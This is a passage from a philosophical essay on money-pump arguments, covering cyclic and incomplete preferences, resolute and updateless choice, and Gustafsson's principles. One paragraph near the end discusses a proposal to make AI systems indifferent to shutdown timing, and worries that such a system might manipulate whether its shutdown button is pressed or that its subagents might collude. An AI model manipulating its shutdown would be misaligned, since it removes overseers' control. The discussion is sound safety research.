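The exploiter in the upfront pump hides nothing and predicts nothing that the agent can't. But it chooses the order of the three offers. Provided that the agent prefers C to A−, the exploiter gets paid only if it offers A− first, then B, then C. None of the other five orders works. If it offered C first, then B, then A−, for example, the agent would take C at once and pay nothing.

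The exploiter must also get the agent to believe that the later offers will come. Gustafsson reports a suggestion by the philosopher Briggs that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects, rather than whether it knows more than the agent. In the upfront pump, the agent pays because it expects offers that the exploiter never has to make.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much belief this takes. Suppose that ending with B instead of A would be as bad for the agent as losing $10, and that the exploiter asks for $1 in its first offer. The agent is risk-neutral, which means that it judges a gamble by its average result. It thinks that if it refuses, the exploiter will make both remaining offers with probability p and otherwise go home. Paying costs it $1 for certain. Refusing leaves it with B with probability p and with A otherwise, for an average loss of $10 × p. So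 it pays only if

10p > 1, that is, p > 1/10

A one-in-ten chance is a weak requirement, and the exploiter can charge more if the agent thinks the further offers are more likely. If the agent gives them a 50% chance, it will pay up to $5.

The threshold rises if the agent separately doubts that the last offer will come. At the second offer, the agent accepts B only because it expects to end up with C if it refuses, but it would keep A if the last offer never came. If C is $10 worse for it than B, and A is $10 better, it takes B only if it thinks the last offer is more likely than not to come. Otherwise it refuses B, and an agent that expects to refuse B has no reason to pay for A−.

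The ruinous version requires a far more believable threat. With the same $10 difference between A and B, refusing the first offer saves the agent just over $1,000,000 if the exploiter goes home, and costs it only $9.99 if the next offer comes and it accepts. The agent therefore pays only if it thinks the chance that the exploiter will go home is less than about one in 100,000. Very few threats are that believable, which is a better reason than the size of the sum to doubt that anyone could carry out this pump.

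The agent must also believe that the exploiter will stop once paid. An exploiter that has just earned $1 for nothing has an obvious reason to come back with the same three offers. In the example, ten such payments would cost the agent as much as ending with B. So the exploiter, like a blackmailer, has to convince the agent both that it will persist after a refusal and that it will stop after a payment.

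It is harder to tell whether the exploiter would hand over B, because Gustafsson and Rabinowicz treat its offers as a fixed part of the agent's situation rather than as its own choices. Suppose the dean asks the candidate for $20 to leave the full professorship as it is, and the candidate refuses. The dean is then supposed to offer him the associate professorship, which would cost the university $500 more and leave it with a less senior professor. The dean might do this, since the money isn't his. An exploiter that had to cover the $500 itself would do better not to make the offer, and a candidate who knew this would refuse to pay the $20 and keep his full professorship for free.

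So when the exploiter would lose something by swapping B for A, the agent has reason to believe the threat only if something holds the exploiter to it. The exploiter might sign a contract that forces it to continue, or leave the offers to a program that it cannot stop. It might have a reputation to protect. An exploiter that loses $5 whenever it hands over B, and earns $1 from each agent that pays, should carry out the threat if stopping would lose it more than five payments from later agents.

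An exploiter that gains from the swap needs no such commitment, but it may not want to run the pump. If having A instead of B is worth $5 to it, it does better to skip the $1 fee and start by offering B, which the agent would accept to avoid ending up with C. Without a commitment, the upfront pump is worth running only for an exploiter that gains something from the swap but less than the fee. The exploiter must also be willing to trade C for A if the agent refuses B, since otherwise the agent would refuse B.

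## The view that an agent who keeps to a plan cannot be pumped

The agent in the upfront pump pays because it foresees that it would trade A for C at the last offer. An agent that could trust itself to turn down C would have no reason to pay at the start. McClennen therefore recommended resolute choice instead of backward induction. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers every outcome its answers could lead to, picks one that is worth choosing, and follows the plan that leads to it.

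### How much resolve the pumps call for

In the pump with repeated offers, the agent ends with A if it accepts none of the three offers, C if it accepts one, B if it accepts two, and A− if it accepts all three. A resolute agent that settles on A refuses C three times. In the upfront pump, it refuses A−, B and C in turn. In both cases the exploiter earns nothing.

Most of these refusals are easy for an agent that trusts itself to keep to the plan. In the upfront pump, accepting A− would leave it with A− and accepting B would leave it with B, but keeping to the plan leaves it with A, which it prefers to both. The plan goes against its preferences only at the last offer, when it could have C instead of A. The same is true of the pump with repeated offers. Accepting the first offer would lead to A−, and accepting only from the second offer on would lead to B. The agent prefers A to both, so only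 the third refusal requires resolve.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* distinguishes rationally choosable plans from rationally implementable ones. A plan is choosable if an agent that was sure of following it could rationally settle on it, and implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each choice along the way. Refusing every offer can be a choosable plan for an agent with cyclic preferences. The dispute over resolute choice is about whether the plan is also implementable, given that the agent prefers C to A when the last offer comes.

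The agent doesn't need to be certain of its resolve. Take the invented numbers for the upfront pump again, with B $10 worse than A and C $10 worse than B, and let q be the chance that the agent would keep to its plan at the last offer. At the second offer, the agent can have B for certain, while refusing B leads to A with probability q and to C otherwise. If it is risk-neutral, it refuses B when

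10q > 10(1 − q), that is, q > 1/2

At the first offer, the agent then expects to end with either A or C. It prefers both to A−, so it refuses to pay. An exploiter so gets nothing from an agent that thinks it is slightly more likely than not to hold out. The exploiter could raise the confidence the agent needs by choosing a worse C, as long as the agent still preferred C to A. If C were $90 worse than B, the agent would have to be more than 90% sure that it would hold out.

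### Whether there is an outcome to plan for

A resolute agent has to pick an outcome from the whole set, and with cyclic preferences it always prefers some other outcome to the one it picks. Whether this rules out a sensible choice depends on the cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one option is worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. Benign cycles are possible on his view because, as Levy also argues, preferences between pairs need not settle what to choose from a larger set.

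Preferences can form a cycle when they come from counting respects, with each of three options beating another in two respects out of three. Such cycles are plausibly benign, because all three options seem equally worth choosing. Rabinowicz also discusses a lawn that people cut across to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so it always seems better to cross again. But after enough crossings the lawn looks so bad that no crossings at all would have been better. These preferences are cyclic, but stopping just before the damage outweighs the time saved is still a sensible choice from the whole set.

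Levy's Maurice also has a benign cycle, since he can happily go to Rome when all three of his options are open. Mr. S. has a vicious cycle if Davidson and his colleagues were right that he cannot choose rationally among the three posts.

Resoluteness protects an agent only if its cycle is benign. A resolute agent with a benign cycle would never pick A− from a set that also contains A, so it plans for something else and keeps its money. A sophisticated agent with the same cycle still pays. If the cycle is vicious, the resolute agent has no outcome worth planning for, and Rabinowicz thinks it faces a quandary. Without a plan, it may fall back on answering each offer as it comes, which gives the exploiter another chance. McClennen avoids the problem by denying that vicious cycles exist, because he holds that any reasonable method of evaluation must leave the agent with something acceptable to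 choose.

Sobel doubted that even a benign cycle is safe. As an agent makes up its mind to take A, it becomes more certain that it will end up with A, which may make another option look more attractive. If this happens with every option, the agent can't settle on any of them, although each looked acceptable before it started to decide.

A plan to end with B raises a smaller difficulty in the pump with repeated offers, because the agent can get B by accepting any two of the three offers. Suppose it planned to accept the first two. After accepting the first, it could refuse the second, accept the third and still get B, so wanting B isn't enough to make it keep to its plan. Rabinowicz concludes that a fully resolute agent must also care about getting B in the way it planned. This matters little to the exploiter, who does not collect the final payment in either case.

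### Wise choice

A resolute agent still has to turn down the offer that tempts it. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen proposed that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates its options. An agent that plans to stop with B may prefer A− to B at the start, but by the time it holds B, it prefers B because it has committed itself. In 1997 he added two other possibilities. Adopting a plan might make it impossible to deviate, or the agent might have a second-order preference for steadfastness that keeps it to the plan even though its ordinary preferences have not changed. McClennen expected the right account to combine all three ideas but admitted that he had not yet worked one out.

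Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a kind of self-control. People have it in varying degrees, can improve it with training, and usually find it easier over short periods than long ones. He thinks it is desirable but denies that rationality requires it. In his view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when it decides, and an agent that can't control its later decisions may still make each of them rationally.

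Rabinowicz compares an agent at different times to a married couple who share their property but trade separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences, but an exploiter can let the wife trade A for C, the husband trade C for B, and the wife trade B back for A, collecting a payment each time. Both can see what is happening, and each acts rationally. The couple would do better if they coordinated, but Rabinowicz does not think that failing to do so makes either of them irrational, and he thinks the same of the agent at different times.

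In 1995 he had proposed a compromise between sophistication and resoluteness, which he calls wise choice. A wise agent considers all the plans in the decision tree, treats as feasible only those it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and chooses the feasible plan with the best outcome. An agent with firm self-control can count refusing every offer as a feasible plan, and so keeps A. An agent that knows it would give in and take C at the last offer can't count that plan as feasible, and may end up paying just as a sophisticated agent does. The protection wise choice gives therefore depends on the agent's self-control. A wise agent doesn't have to expect itself to choose rationally, since it can also plan around foolish choices it predicts it will make.

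### Choosing a policy before the first offer

Some decision theorists think an agent should not reconsider its plan at each offer. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies an answer to everything it might observe, and then follows it. Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and observations, and to work out how it should choose its output. The name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*.

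McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version. Before it receives any input, the algorithm considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates its expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum runs over the ways E the world might go. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the algorithm assigns to E if it implements f. The algorithm finds the mapping f with the highest total and then only has to look up its answers.

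In the upfront pump, an agent has eight possible policies, because it can accept or refuse each of three offers. Four of them accept the first offer and lead to A−, two lead to B, one leads to C and one leads to A. The agent has no reason to pick a policy that leads to A−, since another leads to A. If it picks the policy of refusing every offer, it refuses C at the last offer without reconsidering whether it prefers C to A.

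An agent that keeps to a plan violates decision-tree separability, the principle that only what the agent can still reach should matter to it. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects Gustafsson's whole chain of arguments because the pumps assume separability and, according to the post, so do his replies to agents with foresight or resolve. On this view, some decision problems reward agents that also take account of situations they can no longer reach.

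Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, is such a problem. In one version, someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $50 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1 million only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If his predictions are accurate, an agent with a policy of paying gains $499,975 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, though, an agent that follows separability ignores what would have happened on tails and keeps its $50.

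The example shows that separability can leave an agent worse off, but it relies on a predictor who rewards the agent for its policy. The upfront pump has no such predictor. A policy of refusing C helps the agent there by making it sensible to refuse A− at the start, and the agent has already received that benefit by the time of the last offer. Someone could therefore give up separability in counterfactual mugging and still doubt that the agent in the upfront pump has a reason to refuse C.

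McAllister's formula is also little help to an agent with cyclic preferences. It ranks policies by a number, and such a ranking cannot be cyclic, so an agent that follows the formula has no cycle for an exploiter to use. An updateless agent that keeps its cycle needs another way to pick a policy, and if the cycle is vicious, it has no policy worth picking. The updateless objection is stronger against money pump arguments for other principles, such as independence. The blogger agrees with Gustafsson that preferences should not be cyclic but doubts that the pumps prove it.

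Updateless and resolute agents behave very similarly in a money pump. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes updateless choices as a way of cooperating with one's past self. In comments on an online forum, Gustafsson calls giving up separability a form of resolute choice.

In another forum discussion, a reader of Gustafsson's book complained that separability leaves agents with no memory. The reader imagined someone with cyclic preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms on pizza. She could look through the whole decision tree, rule out every ending in which she had paid for nothing, and stick to a plan that avoided them. Gustafsson answered a similar proposal, for agents that cannot rank all their options. He thinks the agent may remember that it could have had A, but that this memory gives it no reason to reject A− when it has to choose between A− and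 something other than A.

### Four ways of being resolute

Gustafsson defends separability by asking how an agent manages to be resolute. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all. In one, the agent's preferences depend on the history of its choices. In another, the agent keeps to a plan only while it doesn't prefer to deviate. This doesn't protect it in the upfront pump, because there it prefers C to A. The other four correspond roughly to what McClennen and his critics had in mind.

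The simplest account is that the agent keeps to its plan by acting against its preferences, which Gustafsson calls the counter-preferential approach. He considers this irrational because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. If it still prefers C to A at the last offer, it has no further consideration in favour of A. A defender might say that keeping to the plan gives the agent something better than it would have got without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the last offer the alternative to keeping it is C, which the agent prefers.

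Gustafsson's reply is convincing if an agent's reasons can come only from what it can still bring about. Defenders of updatelessness deny this, so they have little reason to accept the reply. Gustafsson argues for separability here rather than merely assuming it, but his argument starts from a premise very close to it. As with Ahmed's self-regulating agent, the reply also doesn't help the exploiter make any money.

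McClennen's original answer, which Gustafsson calls the revision approach, is that the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan. Having decided to refuse everything, it now prefers A to A−, B and C, so it no longer wants to accept the last offer. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to give up its preferences to escape exploitation, those preferences still seem irrational. In his words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." That seems right about an agent that gives up its cycle for good, but less clearly right about one that reverses a single preference while the offers last and then returns to its cycle. In both cases the exploiter collects no fee, which Gustafsson accepts because he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as practical schemes.

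He also objects that changing one's preferences is a separate act. An agent that refuses the first offer and revises its preferences has done more than one that only refuses. The decision tree should therefore show revision as an extra option, which the agent does not have in the original upfront pump. Rabinowicz had already argued against treating resoluteness as an extra option. He thought this would be justified only if the agent chose and carried out its plan in a single decision, whereas a resolute agent can deviate at every offer. His argument works well for an agent that acts against its preferences at the last offer, but less well for one whose preferences changed at the start, since that change largely ensures that the agent keeps to its plan.

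Rabinowicz's argument does not help the constraint approach, because on this approach the agent makes itself unable to deviate and so decides only once. Gustafsson doubts that adopting a plan can remove the ability to deviate, since people can normally depart from their plans. And if the agent can bind itself by other means, it again has an extra option, like Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or not.

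Gustafsson is right that deciding not to trade does not make trading impossible, but the academic candidate could make it impossible, for example by giving a lawyer sole authority over his contracts and irrevocable orders to sign nothing. This would stop the dean even if he had already committed himself to making all three offers, because the candidate keeps his professorship by refusing them. However, it changes the problem, so it does not refute an argument about the original one.

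On the second-order approach, the agent keeps its ordinary preferences but acts on a second-order preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences, which already include any wish to honour its commitments. The second-order preference is then redundant. This is a fair point about how to describe the agent, but the agent is no easier to exploit. If its overall preference is to keep A as planned, an exploiter that counted on its taking C has misjudged it.

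Keeping to a plan can also help agents with orderly preferences that contain no cycles. Imagine an infinite series of offers, which no real exploiter could make. Each offer gives the agent more money, and the agent can stop at any point and keep what it has received. But if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that an agent that can neither bind itself nor influence its later choices has to accept them all. Gustafsson disagrees, because an agent that expected to accept all the later offers would refuse the first. He tentatively suggests that the agent should walk away at the start, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary and the agent would not care about it when it got there. A resolute agent could decide to stop after a thousand offers and keep the money.

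### What it takes to put a price on commitment

Gustafsson has one more reply to agents that revise their preferences or constrain themselves. Suppose the decision tree does include doing so as an extra option at the first offer. He then attaches a cost to that option. If the cost is high enough, the agent prefers its other options, so taking the extra one would be irrational, and the agent is effectively back in the original pump.

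The exploiter can charge no more than it would cost the agent to commit to its plan. Suppose again that the exploiter asks for $1 and that B is $10 worse for the agent than A. The agent will bind itself and keep A if that costs less than $1, and pay the exploiter if it costs more. If keeping to the plan takes only an effort the agent would pay 30 cents to avoid, the exploiter can collect at most 30 cents. To collect $1,000,000.02 in the ruinous version, the exploiter needs an agent for whom commitment costs more than that.

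Committing to a plan may be hard or expensive even without the exploiter's interference, because self-control takes effort and lawyers charge fees. An exploiter that relies on these obstacles needs no new powers, but it must know which agents face them, and it can't charge those agents much. To charge more, it must make commitment harder or more expensive itself. If the agent would bind itself through a contract or a lawyer, the exploiter has to control access to all of them, since one cheap lawyer would defeat the pump. An exploiter with that much control could also profit by selling the agent the means of commitment.

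An exploiter would find it harder to penalise an agent for committing itself in thought, because it would have to detect that the agent had revised its preferences and penalise that revision. Fining everyone who refused C at the last offer would not work as an argument against cyclic preferences, because the fine would also fall on agents who simply prefer A to C. The exploiter has to distinguish refusals that come from a commitment from those that come from an ordinary preference, although the two look the same from outside. It therefore needs something close to mind reading, as well as the power to impose a penalty.

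The exploiter must also make its first offer before the agent adopts a policy. An agent that already has a policy has no need to pay to adopt one. McAllister's algorithm is an example, because it chooses its mapping before it receives any input. A policy can have drawbacks, however. As one participant in a forum discussion noted, an agent can escape every pump by never trading, but it would also miss trades that it had good reason to make.

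None of this refutes Gustafsson, who can make the cost part of his example without explaining who imposes it. The cost doesn't make his argument prove too much, either, because this set-up takes money only from agents that need a commitment to keep A. An agent that prefers A to both B and C refuses all three offers without any plan, so it never has to pay for commitment. The blogger's worry that a strong enough exploiter could exploit anyone therefore doesn't apply to this set-up.

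Gustafsson thinks the argument works as long as the exploiter controls the offers. In his view, a plan by itself gives a rational agent no reason to refuse C, and the set-up can leave out any real means of commitment or make it expensive. McClennen and the defenders of updatelessness think the exploiter must also control whether the agent can keep to its plan, because otherwise the agent will refuse to pay. On Rabinowicz's account, the answer depends on the agent's self-control. Controlling the offers is enough against an agent with little self-control, and even a fairly resolute agent may give in if the exploiter can spread the offers over months.

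## Agents with gaps in their preferences, and pumps that may fail

An agent with cyclic preferences needs self-control to escape the upfront pump, because at the last offer it has to refuse something it prefers. An agent that cannot rank some of its options need not have cyclic preferences, but an exploiter may still be able to lead it from A to B and then to A−.

An agent has a preferential gap between two options when she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who finds an apple and an orange too different to compare. Such gaps violate completeness, the axiom of expected utility theory that requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

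### Why a small payment does not close a gap

In a single choice, a preference gap looks just like indifference, since the agent may take either option. They differ when one option gets slightly better or worse. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) compares a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone takes a dollar out of one pot, an agent that was indifferent between the pots will now prefer the other. But an agent with a preference gap between the egg and the album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

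Gustafsson builds this insensitivity into his definition of a gap, because otherwise a gap would not differ in practice from indifference. He also assumes that if the gap survives a souring of the apple, it survives some souring of the orange too.

Some invented scores show how large a payment a gap can survive. Suppose the agent cares about crunch and juice. The apple scores 10 for crunch and 0 for juice, and the orange scores the reverse. The agent can't decide whether crunch should count for 60% and juice for 40%, or the other way round, so it prefers a fruit only if that fruit comes out ahead on both weightings. On the first weighting the apple beats the orange by 6 to 4, and on the second it loses by 4 to 6. If the apple comes with a payment worth s points, it still wins on the first weighting as long as

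6 − s > 4, that is, s < 2

The gap therefore remains after any payment worth less than 2 points, so an exploiter that relies on it has to charge less than that.

### An exploiter left with an orange too few

The simplest pump against such an agent is the single-souring pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent starts with A, the apple, and the exploiter offers B, the orange, in exchange. If the agent refuses, it keeps A and the series ends. If it accepts, the exploiter offers A− for B, and the agent ends with one or the other. With ∥ for a preferential gap, its preferences are:

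A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A

At the second offer, the agent has a gap between B and A−, so neither accepting nor declining is irrational. At the first offer, it has a gap between A and B, so accepting may seem harmless. If it accepts both offers, it has paid for an apple that it could have kept for free.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either offer. A pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require every step, as in the upfront pump, and non-forcing if they merely permit some of the steps. The single-souring pump is non-forcing, and Gustafsson considers such pumps implausible as ways of making money. The agent may stop at B, and the exploiter will then have swapped an orange for an apple without collecting a fee.

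Whether this risk is worth taking depends on the odds. Let r be the chance that an agent holding B goes on to take A−, g the exploiter's gain if it does, and l the exploiter's loss if it stops. The exploiter makes money on average if

rg > (1 − r)l, that is, r > l / (g + l)

Suppose the fee is $1 and an unwanted swap costs the exploiter $4. The exploiter then breaks even if the agent continues 80% of the time. An agent that decides by tossing a coin continues only half the time, so the exploiter loses $1.50 on average.

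The exploiter does better to repeat only the offer that failed than to run the whole pump again, because each full round has the same odds. If the agent tosses a new coin each time, three offers of A− raise the chance of payment to 7/8, and the exploiter earns 37.5 cents on average. The exploiter could also choose goods that it values almost equally. If an unwanted swap cost it only 25 cents, it would break even with a 20% chance of payment.

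So a persistent exploiter can profit from an agent that picks at random, even though nothing in the agent's preferences requires it to pay. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) accepts that agents with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps, but argues that the pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

### Refusing the first trade as a precaution

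Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would refuse the orange at the start. Taking it could lead to A−, which is worse than A, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A.

Gustafsson supports this precaution with a longer argument. Accepting both offers is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with A− when it could have kept A. A series of choices can be irrational only if at least one of the choices is, provided that the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. The second choice is not irrational, since A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so the mistake must be the first trade. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so the first trade is a mistake even if the agent would have stopped at B.

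This conclusion is odd if the agent is certain that it would stop, for example because it always settles such cases by keeping what it has. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on the agent's expectations, so it applies to this agent too. That is true, but it means that the agent has to guard against a choice it knows it won't make.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes a rule that lets the agent take the orange safely. The agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will therefore refuse A−, however often the exploiter offers it. The chance r is zero, and the exploiter gets the unwanted swap every time.

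Thornley's rule takes less self-control than resolute choice, because an agent that refuses A− keeps B, and it doesn't prefer A− to B. He argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can use backward induction.

To see why, suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if it also preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that had foreseen this would have kept X.

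To avoid paying in the single-souring pump, the agent only needs to remember the apple and recognise A− as the same apple at a worse price. It can forget any refused option that it likes less than another refused option. If it has turned down both A and A−, for example, it only needs to remember A, because any option it likes less than A− is also one it likes less than A.

Foresight keeps the agent out of situations where the rule forbids every option. Suppose the agent trades its apple for a voucher, then discovers that it can exchange the voucher only for an apple with a $1 charge or an apple with a $2 charge. The rule forbids both. If the agent had known this beforehand, it would have kept its apple.

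If the agent follows the rule without error, no exploiter that satisfies the equal-knowledge condition can make it pay in a known series of offers. A swindler might do better by disguising the soured apple or by waiting until the agent forgets what it gave up. But waiting for the agent to forget may not earn much. Suppose the agent forgets one time in five and then tosses a coin, so that it pays one time in ten. With a fee of $1, the exploiter profits only if an unwanted swap costs it less than about 11 cents. Even if the exploiter repeated the last offer until every forgetful agent had paid, it would profit only if the swap cost it less than 25 cents.

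Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends this defence to problems that include chance events. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, and opportunistic if it also escapes non-forcing pumps and never passes up a sure gain. He doesn't require the agent's preferences to be transitive, only that they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next.

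If the outcomes are certain, even a myopic agent of this kind is unexploitable. To be opportunistic as well, it needs a further rule that Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent rejects any that was strictly worse than another at an earlier point. In the single-souring pump, an agent holding B finds both B and A− acceptable when it compares only those two. But the plan that ends with A− was worse than keeping A from the start, so the agent has to stop at B.

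Petersen proves that this rule protects both naive and sophisticated agents when the outcomes are certain. With chance events, his result for naive agents requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. His result for sophisticated agents doesn't need this restriction.

### Paying to avoid a higher price

A cautious agent can avoid the single-souring pump, but Gustafsson describes two pumps meant to work against such an agent. In the dual-souring pump, the agent first picks one of two pairs, A− and B or A and B−, and then takes one option from that pair. Each pair contains a soured version of an option that is unsoured in the other, so neither pair is the cautious choice. But the exploiter may again end up with an ordinary swap, as in Cantwell's three-way pump.

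The precaution pump removes that risk by getting the agent to pay at the first offer. It uses A−−, which is A soured twice, and B−, which is B soured once. The payments are small enough that the agent has a preference gap between any version of A and any version of B it compares. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers, each in exchange for A. The series ends if it accepts one, and if it refuses all four, it keeps A. The table is again easiest to read from the bottom up.

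| Offer | The exploiter would offer | Refusing could lead to | A cautious agent would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | accept |
| 2 | A−− | B | accept or refuse |
| 3 | B | A or B− | accept |
| 4 | B− | A | accept or refuse |

At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might choose either. Refusing B at the third offer could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to B, so a cautious agent accepts B. At the second offer, it might then choose either A−− or B. Refusing A− at the first offer could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. So it accepts A−, paying once to avoid possibly paying twice.

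The recommended moves don't all end the series, because the agent may refuse the second offer. Gustafsson still gives a proof by contradiction like the one for the upfront pump. If the agent could reach all four offers without a mistake, refusing the third would be a mistake, so it could not reach the fourth. If it could reach the first three, it would accept B at the third and might accept or refuse the second, so refusing the first would be a mistake. If it could reach only the first two, it would accept A−− at the second, and refusing the first would again be a mistake. He adds that this pump, like the upfront pump, has a ruinous version.

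The pump forces payment only from an agent that takes precautions whatever the odds. Take the invented fruit scores again, and let each souring cost half a point. A− then scores 5.5 on the first weighting and 3.5 on the second. Suppose the agent thinks that if it refused A−, it would take A−− with probability t and otherwise end with B. If it judges this gamble by its average score, the gamble is worth 4 + t on the first weighting and 6 − 3t on the second. A− always wins on the first weighting, but it wins on the second only if

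3.5 > 6 − 3t, that is, t > 5/6

If the agent is 83% sure or less that it would later pay double, it has a preference gap between paying and refusing. It may then refuse A−, so the exploiter again risks having to hand over B.

Thornley's rule protects the agent completely. If the agent refuses A−, it can't later take A−−, which it likes less, and if it also refuses B, it can't later take B−. So it ends with A or B, and because it foresees this, it has no reason to pay for A−. Petersen's myopic agent also refuses A− at the first offer, because it prefers the A it already has. The precaution pump targets agents that look ahead and distrust what they foresee.

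Gustafsson rejects Thornley's rule because it violates decision-tree separability, which is also why he rejects resolute choice. In replies to Thornley on an online forum, he adds that immunity to pumps cannot justify the rule by itself, since an agent could also gain it by completing its preferences.

That last point is correct, but following the rule requires less of the agent than completing its preferences. To complete them, it would have to rank the apple and the orange, or become indifferent between them, although it sees no reason to do either. To follow the rule, it only has to settle some open choices in a particular way. Gustafsson and Thornley also have different questions. Gustafsson wants to know whether gaps are irrational, whereas Thornley wants to know whether advanced artificial agents will have them. For Thornley's question, the existence of an easy defence matters more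 than whether every philosopher approves of it.

Thornley points out that Gustafsson relies on completeness as a premise when he uses money pumps to defend transitivity, independence and continuity. If the argument for completeness fails, an agent with gaps in its preferences can resist those arguments too, although the pumps against cyclic preferences are unaffected.

### Whether the defence closes the gap after all

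An agent that has given up A for B and now refuses A− behaves as if it preferred B to A−. If it keeps refusing options, its behaviour might gradually become that of an agent with complete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that something like this must happen for the agent to do as well as it can. They treat an agent with gaps as a group of subagents that can make contracts with one another. If the group still ends up with what they call strong incompleteness, it could change its contract and do strictly better in some cases.

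For example, suppose the agent has ten apples and ten oranges. One subagent wants apples, the other wants oranges, and each can veto a trade. A coin toss will decide whether someone offers them three oranges for an apple or three apples for an orange. Either trade would hurt one subagent, so without a contract they refuse both. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, they will have eleven of each fruit on average, which both prefer. But after the toss they have to make a trade that one of them would have vetoed, so the agent acts as if it ranked bundles that it couldn't compare before.

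The group that refuses both trades has missed a gain but paid nothing, so nobody has exploited it. Petersen's agent would also avoid missing the gain, since it chooses among whole plans and would reject the plan of refusing both. In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

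Petersen replies that a single choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent that picks B from a set containing A, B and a slightly improved A might pick the improved A next time, which it would never do if it strictly preferred B. He also considers agents that don't know what options may come up later, and proves that the rule doesn't complete their preferences at all if no new options appear. If new ones do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the rule can complete their preferences. The exploiter collects nothing in either case, so the dispute is about how the agent behaves once it has protected itself.

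This matters to Thornley and Petersen because of Thornley's proposal to give an AI system preferential gaps between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times, so that it has no reason to spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. The system might acquire such a reason if its preferences became complete. Wentworth worries that a system that commits to a plan at the start could then work to ensure that someone presses the button, or that nobody does. Petersen agrees that gaps alone would not prevent this and says that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to address it. He also concedes that in a system built from several subagents, collusion between them looks like the main initial obstacle.

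## The view that no real exploiter is needed

Most people with cyclic preferences will never meet anyone who knows their preferences, has the right goods to trade and can commit to a schedule of offers. Gustafsson thinks this makes no difference to whether their preferences are rational. He thinks that depends on what the preferences would make an agent do if it faced a pump.

### Two principles in place of an exploiter

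Gustafsson's argument relies on two principles. One of them, the Principle of Unexploitability, is about what an agent does. Under this principle, a rational agent that knows every offer in advance and could keep X by turning them all down does not follow a plan that leaves it with X−, a souring of X that it likes less.

Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then it is irrational to have those preferences in any situation. Gustafsson justifies this by denying that there is rational luck. On his view, whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation they happen to be in.

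In the upfront pump, the agent knows all three offers and could keep A by refusing them, but it accepts A−. This violates the Principle of Unexploitability, and Gustafsson argues that the agent's cyclic preferences force it to do so. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, those preferences are irrational even in a hermit who never trades.

For this reason, Gustafsson considers an agent's chance of meeting a pump irrelevant. Richard Pettigrew objected that an agent may think it will probably never face one, and Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. Gustafsson replies that he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are harmful or that orderly ones are useful.

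The imagined exploiter must still let the agent refuse without losing anything. A robber with a gun has enormous power over his victim, but a victim who hands over $20 doesn't violate the Principle of Unexploitability, because he could not have kept both the money and his life by walking away. Gains from force therefore don't count as exploitation, which partly answers the blogger's worry that a strong enough exploiter could exploit anyone.

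The pump must also be possible, which Gustafsson admits is a substantial assumption. Levy's Maurice, for example, might say that he prefers mountaineering to the option of staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. Nobody could offer him that choice, because offering the mountains would add a second alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. If Maurice's preferences are still cyclic when the option is described as staying at home without being a coward, an exploiter could offer him the choices the pump needs.

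### Ramsey's cunning bettor

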